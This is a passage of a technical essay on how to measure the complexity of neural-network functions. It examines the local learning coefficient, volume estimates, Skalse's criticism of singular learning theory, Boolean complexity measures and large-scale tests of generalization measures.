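The linear fits are less impressive than they look, because they leave out some of the saved copies and both quantities generally rise during training. The group reports that plots against the training step look much like those against the LLC, so another quantity that grows during training might fit equally well. The paper also describes the relation sometimes using the number of values and sometimes using its logarithm, the number of bits, but the formula predicts a linear relation only for bits.

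The formula also predicts far too few bits per weight. The LLC estimates are in the hundreds, so for the largest model it predicts less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, whereas even a weight with only two possible values takes one bit. Urdshals and colleagues list such unrealistically low estimates among the method's serious problems.

The tether may be one cause. The experiments used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, and at these settings, even with perfect sampling, the estimate for a loss of w² would be 0.08 instead of 0.5. The experiments therefore support using the estimate as a rough guide to how hard a model is to compress, but they do not show that it equals λ.

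### Measuring the volume itself

The exponent also does not reflect the constant factor in V(c). At c = 0.01, the interval where the loss is at most c has length 0.2 for a loss of w², but only 0.02 for a loss of 1,000,000w⁴, even though the second loss has half the λ. The second interval is longer only when c is below one millionth.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, therefore estimate the volume directly. They want to compare unrelated networks at tolerances of practical size, including ones that have not reached a loss minimum. Their method also needs far fewer samples than the LLC estimate.

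The local volume of a trained network is the probability that the random distribution used to initialize it would produce weights in a particular region around the trained weights. This region contains all the weights one can reach by moving in a straight line from the trained weights before the network's predictions change too much. The usual limit is an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

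In the simplest version, which measures ordinary volume, Scherlis and Belrose draw random directions, find the distance r to the edge of the region along each one, and average r^N, where N is the number of weights. In a thousand dimensions, a direction that is 10% longer counts about 10^41 times as much. A few rare directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a sample usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by using gradient statistics that the optimizer already stores to draw flat directions more often. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so they treat a higher estimate as more accurate.

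For the 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits normally used to store a weight. Either the estimate is still far too low, or the initial distribution is a poor code for trained weights.

Differences between networks may be more informative than the totals. Scherlis and Belrose trained one CIFAR-10 classifier normally and "poisoned" another by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had a smaller volume, even when they measured it on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behave alike. This fits the idea that bad generalization goes with greater complexity. But the poisoned network also had to learn wrong answers for the extra images, which takes additional information whether or not that idea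 is true.

As Scherlis and Belrose tightened the limit c on KL divergence, the volume of the Pythia model fell roughly as c^(N/2), as it would if the divergence curved upwards in every direction. This exponent is over 15 million, while LLC estimates are in the hundreds. They suggest that the difference comes from measuring predictions instead of loss, or from the Gaussian initial distribution, which limits how much flat directions can contribute. Their use of straight lines may also matter, because a random line almost never runs exactly along a flat valley. The distance r along the line to the limit therefore shrinks as √c, and r^N as c^(N/2), even where valleys exist.

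### Skalse's criticism

Both λ and the local volume depend on how a particular network represents a function. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that a function with a low λ is therefore not necessarily simple, and that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalize.

Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that learns polynomials of up to degree four. One weight gives the constant term, while the coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five weights. Both x² and x⁴ fit the single training point, (1, 1). Skalse argues that the model is biased toward x⁴, the more complex function, because more changes to the weights leave x⁴ unchanged than leave x² unchanged.

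The example does not quite work. With enough data to determine the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, whether it is zero or one, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. The logarithmic factors in the volume favour x².

A model with one weight makes the point better:

f(x) = (2w − w²) × x².

At w = 0 this is the zero function. The error nearby is about 2w × x², so the squared loss grows as w² and λ = 1/2. At w = 1 the function is x². Since 2w − w² = 1 − (w − 1)², the squared loss there grows as (w − 1)⁴ and λ = 1/4. The LLC therefore ranks x² as simpler than the zero function, the opposite of the order one would expect from Kolmogorov complexity.

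Daniel Murfet, who later led the Pythia compression study, agreed in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that such models can exist. He replied that the LLC was never meant to measure a function's complexity independently of the model. It measures how much information it takes to refine nearly correct weights in a given network, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is closer to an absolute measure.

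Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory leaves out the map from weights to functions. The value of λ depends on that map, as well as the data and the prior over weights. He added that for ideal Bayesian learning, the expected error on new data shrinks as λ/n.

Defenders of λ consider its dependence on the architecture a merit, because training searches through a network's weights rather than through computer programs. If networks learn the functions that are easy to represent in their own weights, λ will be a better predictor of what they learn than Kolmogorov complexity wherever the two measures disagree. One participant argued that in that case singular learning theory would be the better theory of deep learning. Skalse replied that networks do typically learn functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, because otherwise they would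 not generalize.

The two measures may often agree in neural networks. Another participant pointed out that a network with more hidden units than its target requires has spare units whose weights can change freely, which lowers λ. For example, a network with one input, one output, no offsets and four hidden units with the swish activation has eight weights. If the target needs all four units, λ is generally 4, but if the target is the zero function, λ is at most 1.125 by Kurumadani's bound.

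Skalse accepts that his example is pathological and that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he considers this link an extra assumption. He argues that once we assume the map from weights to functions favours simple functions, that bias explains generalization without singular learning theory.

Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but he agrees that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data.

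### Does large volume explain generalization?

Skalse's own explanation assumes that training resembles drawing at random from the weights that fit the data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe a related hypothesis: weights that generalize well occupy most of the parameter volume that has zero training error, so SGD is likely to land among them.

Earlier tests had given conflicting results. One group drew random weights until the network fitted up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks did worse than those trained with SGD. Another group estimated volumes with much more data and often found that typical solutions were as good as those from SGD. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference.

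One study used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a count of weight settings. The smallest network has 75,958 weights, which gives far too many settings to count directly. An algorithm flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally, how strongly it avoids each one shows how many settings produce it.

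The table gives test accuracy on MNIST for typical settings with zero training error and for networks trained by gradient descent.

| Training images | Base network, typical | Base network, trained | Deeper network, typical | Deeper network, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 29.5% | 55.2% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 70.5% | 78.8% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 85.5% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. With 30 images, the base network's architecture accounts for a rise to 28.5%, and gradient descent adds 30 percentage points. With 600 images, gradient descent adds 13.5 points. Across all architectures and both image sets, gradient descent's advantage shrank between 30 and 300 images, but it sometimes grew between 300 and 600, as in the deeper network.

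The shrinking gap only weakly supports the volume hypothesis, because with enough data almost any learner that fits the training set will do well. As Skalse notes, the puzzle is how networks generalize from little data, which is where typical solutions fell furthest behind trained ones. The result may not carry over to ordinary networks, whose weights vary continuously.

Pakman and colleagues also argue that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. Suppose two tasks have the same training set but opposite labels on every other input. The volumes are identical, yet every solution that generalizes on one task fails on the other. The claim that good solutions fill most of the volume therefore has no meaning until one specifies the task, and then it nearly repeats the claim that typical solutions generalize. Pakman and colleagues attribute large volume to simplicity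 bias.

The hypothesis is not entirely tautological, because it also implies that good generalization does not depend on how the optimizer chooses among solutions. That implication was false for these networks with 30 images. But the hypothesis does not explain why the functions with large volumes suit real tasks. Explaining that requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on volume, such as LZ complexity or total influence, and evidence that real tasks are simple under the same measure.

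## How disagreement among measures affects claims of simplicity bias

Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity and total influence both measure a function's complexity without considering the volume of weights that compute it, but they often rank functions in opposite orders. The table lists the values for the six seven-bit test functions.

| Function | LZ complexity | DNF length | Total influence | Fourier degree |
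|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single bit (x1) | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder mod 5 ("01001" repeated) | 31.5 | at least 100 | 4.36 | 7 |
| Majority | 70 | 140 | 2.19 | 7 |
| Parity | 91 | 448 | 7 | 7 |
| Typical random | highest of the six (scores reach about 179) | roughly 128 | about 3.5 | usually 7 |

The six functions form 15 pairs. All four measures agree on which function is simpler in the nine pairs that include the constant or the single-bit function. For the other six pairs, Fourier degree usually gives a tie, and LZ complexity and total influence disagree on three. The remainder function is simpler than both majority and a typical random function by LZ complexity, but more complex than either by total influence. Parity is simpler than a typical random function by LZ complexity, but it has the highest possible total influence and the greatest DNF length.

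Parity is the most complex function by total influence, but it is simpler than nearly all other functions by LZ complexity. A network's failure to learn parity is therefore not evidence for or against simplicity bias unless the measure is stated.

### Why the measures agree on random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several complexity measures correlate across random networks with Boolean inputs, and *Neural Redshift* found the same for networks with two continuous inputs. But a correlation describes only the sampled functions, and label balance alone can produce one.

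Total influence, compressed size and formula length can rise together even in functions with no structure beyond their label balance. Suppose each of a function's 128 outputs is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. Flipping one of the seven input bits then changes the output with probability 2p(1 − p), so total influence averages 14p(1 − p). As p increases from 0.05 to 0.5, this average rises from 0.67 to 3.5. Entropy rises from 0.29 to 1 bit per output, so the truth table compresses less well. Formulas also tend to get longer, because there are more exceptional inputs to list.

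Functions like parity rarely appear in such samples. Parity and its negation are the only seven-bit functions with a total influence of 7, and a sample that contains neither can show a strong correlation regardless of how those two functions score.

Mingard argues that the choice of LZ complexity is not fundamental, because other measures give similar results. This argument is reasonable for the functions that random networks usually produce, but it does not extend to the targets researchers pick for experiments, such as modular arithmetic, parities and repeating patterns, because the measures disagree on these functions.

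### From simplicity to generalization

The usual explanation of why networks generalize has two premises:

1. Networks favour functions with low complexity C.
2. The functions we want networks to learn have low C.

The conclusion is that networks tend to find functions that predict well on new data. This follows only if C is the same complexity measure in both premises.

The Boolean experiments of Mingard and colleagues used the same measure, LZ complexity, for the functions that networks produce and for the targets. Arguments about real data often lack this consistency. Mingard and colleagues support the claim that real targets are simple by citing Goldblum and co-authors, who argue that real-world data have low complexity and that networks designed for one domain can often compress data from another. But compressible inputs can have complex labels. For example, the 128 seven-bit inputs,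 listed in counting order, are about as compressible as a dataset can be, yet their labels can still be random.

The premises that networks favour simple functions and that a particular function is simple support the conclusion that networks favour that function only if both use the same measure of complexity. For example, the remainder function is simple when measured by program length, but a bias towards low total influence would not help networks learn it. Copying a binary number is another example. A program can copy every bit with one rule, but an ordinary network has separate weights for each output. If it trains only on odd numbers, the last bit is always 1, so nothing in the data makes the last output depend on the last input.

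### The circularity objection

The claim that networks favour simple functions is true by definition if complexity C is defined as −log2 P(f), where P(f) is the function prior. Random networks then favour functions of low C whatever those functions look like. Saying that real targets have low C would mean only that networks readily produce them, which is close to what the argument was supposed to explain. Skalse's criticism of the local learning coefficient raises a related problem, since that measure also depends on how a network represents a function.

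Claims of simplicity bias can also become circular, less obviously, if researchers try many measures and keep the one under which their networks look simple. Kolmogorov complexity does not prevent this, because its values depend on the choice of programming language.

The best reply is to fix the complexity measure C in advance and compute it for the target without using a network, though the measure may still come from studying networks. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposes such a measure, called leap complexity. For a Boolean target, one expands the function into parities and adds the terms one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new input bits that any term introduces, using the order that makes this number smallest. The function x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 has a leap of 1, while x1x2x3 alone has a leap of 3.

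The paper conjectures that the time SGD needs grows roughly as a power of the number of inputs, with the exponent set by the leap. It proves a version of this for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, under technical assumptions about how SGD runs. The conjecture is falsifiable because the leap can be computed before training. Earlier work had already found degenerate Boolean functions with a leap of 1 that two-layer networks do not learn at the expected speed.

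Leap complexity gives yet another ranking of the test functions. Parity has a leap of 7, but majority and the remainder function have a leap of 1, because all their single-bit coefficients are non-zero. A random function almost always has a leap of 1 as well. The measure describes how hard it is to find a few relevant bits among many irrelevant ones, not how complicated the function of those bits is.

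A measure that depends on the network can also make falsifiable predictions, if researchers test it on data other than the data that defined it. For example, the frequencies of functions under random weights could have failed to predict which functions SGD finds. This answers the objection that the first premise is empty, but explaining why real targets have low C still requires evidence about the tasks themselves.

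### Is the bias strong enough?

A network can be more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one and still usually compute a complex function, as the tanh network with large weights did. To usually compute a simple function, it needs a bias strong enough to offset the number of complex functions, which depends on the complexity measure.

Under an ideal compression measure, the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Under total influence, the two constant functions score 0, parity and its negation score 7, and nearly all the rest score close to 3.5. A bias towards low influence has to outweigh the large number of functions near 3.5, but there are no more functions at 7 than at 0. The usual argument that complex functions outnumber simple ones therefore applies to typical random functions but not to parity.

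Mingard also states the condition without any complexity measure, by ranking functions from most to least probable. Under Zipf's law, probability is proportional to 1/rank, so the functions ranked 1,001 to 2,000 are together about as probable as those ranked 2,001 to 4,000. Mingard argues that if probability falls more slowly than this, some error on unseen inputs is guaranteed, and that if it falls faster, the network underfits many targets. Using ranks avoids the disagreement between measures, but the condition then doesn't require simple functions to be more probable, since a network could satisfy it with any ordering of the functions.

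### Simple compared with what?

Some studies choose a class of simple functions and measure how much of a network's performance those functions explain, instead of assigning a complexity score. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) does this with linear classifiers.

They used mutual information, written I(F; Y), which is the number of bits that a network's predictions F provide about the labels Y. If L is the prediction of a linear classifier, the part of the network's performance that L explains is

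μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

where the last term is what F still tells us about Y once we know L. If the network's predictions are the same as the linear classifier's, the last term is zero and L explains everything.

The baseline for μ is above zero because even unrelated classifiers overlap when both are often right. Suppose the two labels are equally common, a network F and a linear classifier L are each right 75% of the time for each label, and their errors are independent given the label. Each classifier's prediction provides 0.189 bits of information about the label. Once L's prediction is known, F's adds only 0.143 bits, so μ is 0.046 bits, or 24% of the network's performance.

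Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks with plain SGD and a small step size on several two-class tasks. One was to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image belongs to the first five classes or the last five. When the network's performance first matched that of the best linear classifier, a linear classifier explained 80% of that performance. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels explained only 31%. As training continued, the network's performance improved, but the amount the linear classifier explained stayed about the same.

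This is good evidence that the early network resembles a linear classifier more than its accuracy alone would imply. But the 80% is somewhat inflated, because several linear classifiers did equally well on this task and the group searched for the one that best matched the network, an advantage the random classifier did not have. The result also covers only agreement on the data distribution, and Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the network's decision boundary may be very complex even when a linear classifier agrees with most of its predictions.

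They then extended the method to non-linear classifiers, using convolutional networks of increasing depth. A function now counts as simple if a shallow convolutional network can learn it, rather than if it is linear in the pixels. They expect the order in which SGD learns functions to depend on the algorithm, the initialization and the architecture.

Changing which class of functions counts as simple can reverse which of two functions ranks as simpler. On seven-bit inputs, a linear classifier can compute majority exactly but can match parity on at most 84 of the 128 inputs. If the simple functions are instead parities of subsets of the bits, along with their negations, the class includes parity, and its best match to majority is correct on exactly 84 inputs. A finding that networks learn linear functions first is therefore evidence of simplicity bias only if a separate argument justifies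 treating linear functions as the simple ones.

### Tasks that need a different bias

Teney and Jiang tested how well the usual bias suits different tasks by learning the activation function from data. They represented the function as a curve with about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from scratch with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve performance on held-out data. They measured the trained networks' complexity by total variation along lines between training examples.

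The best complexity for a network depended on the form of the output, even with the same images. When networks sorted MNIST digits into ten classes, ReLUs were close to the best choice, and accuracy had no clear relation to complexity. When networks output the digit's value as a number, accuracy rose with complexity, and the learned activations did better than ReLUs. Anyone who claims that image data suit simple functions therefore needs to specify the outputs as well as the images.

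On 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but learned activations closed the gap. A small change in a table entry, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the correct answer. Accuracy peaked at low complexity on some of these datasets and at high complexity on others, so no single level of complexity is best even for tabular data.

A preference for simple features can also lead a network to ignore useful ones. In one experiment, each training image combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. With an activation function learned for the photographs, the network used them more, but its accuracy stayed below that of a network trained only on informative photographs.

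Learned activations gave some of their largest gains on modular arithmetic. For addition modulo 27, a network with a learned activation converged about ten times faster than one with ReLUs. Across 22 arithmetic tasks, an activation learned on all of them reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs. Addition modulo 27 has a very short rule, so a general bias towards short rules cannot explain the ReLU network's difficulty, and the network's bias must favour some other kind of simplicity.

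These experiments are good evidence that the ReLU's bias is not the best for every task, but weaker evidence that too little complexity is the reason. The group tuned the activations to each task, which gave the tuned activations an advantage over a fixed ReLU, and a new activation changes more than the complexity of the learned function. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, networks with learned activations and networks with ReLUs differed in accuracy at the same complexity. Teney and Jiang conclude that complexity is only one dimension of a network's bias, and they accept that a preference for simple functions works well on average.

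### Large tests of generalization measures

Many researchers judge a complexity measure by whether it predicts generalization. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN to the same loss threshold, varying batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. They then compared about 40 measures with the generalization gap.

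The basic score was Kendall's τ, which is based on how often, across all pairs of networks, the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. It is 1 if the order is always right, −1 if always wrong, and 0 if there is no relation. Without ties, a score of 0.362 means 68% of the pairs are in the right order.

But a measure can have a high τ even if it tracks only one training setting. Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that captures a network's depth perfectly and orders networks of equal depth at random. In their data, it would have a τ of 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, computed τ separately for each of the seven settings and averaged the results. The depth measure scored only 0.11 on this stricter average, called Ψ. A measure that was perfect for one setting and useless for the other six would score 1/7, or about 0.14.

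A training setting might also change both the measure and the gap without one causing the other. A larger batch, for example, could raise both. To address this, Jiang and colleagues used conditional independence to test whether the measure still carries information about the gap once the training settings are known. They call their approach only a small step towards establishing causes.

Many measures based on the size of the weights predicted the generalization gap poorly. The product of the layers' spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the gap, meaning that networks with higher supposed complexity tended to generalize better. Measures of sharpness did best overall, including some from PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the error of networks with randomly perturbed weights. Optimization speed and gradient noise were also predictive.

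*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues against judging measures by their average performance. It tested 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, with 1,600,000 ranking evaluations. It grouped the comparisons into environments, such as a particular change to one training setting with the others fixed. For each environment, it recorded how often each measure predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization. If a measure is always wrong in one environment out of 100 and always right in the rest, its average error is 1%, but its worst-case error is 100%.

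Every one of the 24 measures had at least one environment in which it was always wrong. This criterion is severe, because a measure fails if it has a single bad environment. Some measures were fairly robust on SVHN when the paper considered only 90% of the environments. None of these measures is therefore a universal predictor of generalization, but a measure could still work under known conditions.

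In *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures*, Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues (2021) studied measures that can assess individual layers, and released a dataset of trained models for testing them. They report that such measures can be effective across different models, datasets and stages of training.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) argues that no measure computed from only the learned function and the training data can accurately predict the error on every task, because two tasks can share a training set but have different labels elsewhere, as in Pakman and colleagues' example. Doing better requires an assumption about which tasks are likely.

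*Position* (2025) examines how much generalization measures change when training changes slightly. One PAC-Bayesian measure scored between 0.047 and 0.137, depending on the dataset and architecture. The number of parameters scored a perfect 0.000 because training does not affect it. Stability is therefore useful only in a measure that also distinguishes between networks.

### Predicting generalization is a different task

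Jiang and colleagues define a complexity measure as any quantity that rises or falls with some aspect of generalization and does not use validation data. This definition includes gradient noise, which is a property of the training run, not of the function it produced. A quantity can therefore predict generalization well without measuring the function's complexity.

A good measure of complexity can fail to predict accuracy. The constant function is simple on every task, but it is accurate only if nearly all the labels are the same. On Teney and Jiang's regression tasks, networks that were more complex as measured by total variation were also more accurate. This does not mean that total variation measured their complexity wrongly.

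The failures in these large tests therefore do not refute simplicity bias, and the relative success of sharpness does not show that sharp solutions are complex functions. Most of the measures were also based on weights or training, so the tests provide little evidence about LZ complexity, total influence or effective degree. Zhang and colleagues' main test of effective degree covered only 27 configurations of one architecture, a much narrower range than Jiang and colleagues considered necessary.

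### Is there one measure of complexity?

The evidence supports the claim that the functions random networks produce frequently tend to have short descriptions, but some functions with short descriptions are rare. Parity, for example, has a short program despite its maximal total influence, and many networks do not favour it. This is a difficulty for the view that practical measures approximate a single true complexity, usually Kolmogorov complexity, which is how Teney and Jiang describe frequency, compressibility and sensitivity. The view does explain why the measures often agree, since each detects some of the ways in which a function can be simple.

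Mingard concludes instead that each architecture has its own ranking of functions. Parity is far rarer among random transformers than among random LSTMs, which supports this. However, even a measure designed around an architecture may not match how often that architecture produces each function. Mingard prefers DNF length for the discrete network because the network's weights encode formulas. To compute x1, a single-literal formula, such a network with seven inputs and 64 hidden units needs x1 without a negation in essentially every clause. A random clause meets this condition with probability 1/3, so the function's probability is about (1/3)^64, or 3 × 10^-31.

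The function that returns 1 on every input except one has a DNF length of 7, compared with 1 for the function that returns a single input bit. Yet it is more than 10^25 times as probable, with a probability around 10^-4, because random clauses together usually cover almost every input. DNF length still helps to explain the effect of weight decay in this network, but it is a poor guide to the network's prior for these two functions.

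A single number can be a useful measure of complexity when the functions under study vary mainly along one dimension. For example, LZ complexity predicted which Boolean targets networks would learn well, even among targets with balanced labels. A third view, that no single number is useful, is therefore too strong if taken literally. It does have some support from the SVHN result, and *Neural Redshift* observes that different architectures produce distinctive textures at similar levels of complexity.

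The second view fits the evidence best, provided that one can compute the measure without training the network it is meant to explain. Different measures can then be useful for different architectures and tasks. Their scores are not interchangeable, and evidence for a bias under one measure is evidence for a bias under another only if someone has tested it on functions that the two measures rank differently.

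### What a claim should report

A reader can judge a claim of simplicity bias if the researchers report the following:

- **What they measured.** This could be the input-output function, a representation, the weights or the training procedure. For a function, they should say whether they used labels, probabilities or raw scores, and on which inputs.
- **The exact measure and its settings.** These include the order of the truth table for LZ complexity, the maximum degree for polynomial fits and the block size for prequential codes. They should also list any other measures they tried.
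- **The baseline.** Random functions, random weights that fit the same data and an earlier point in training answer different questions.
- **Controls for simpler explanations.** Label balance can account for a low LZ score, and the scale of the outputs can account for a low Jacobian norm.
- **The strength of the bias.** They should report how much total probability falls at each level of complexity, as well as whether individual simple functions are more probable.
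- **The complexity of the target under the same measure.** Without this, a bias towards simple functions does not explain good performance on the task.
- **A second measure, tested where it disagrees with the first.** Parity and the repeated "01001" table are suitable for Boolean networks. On continuous inputs, fine regular stripes separate frequency from compressibility.
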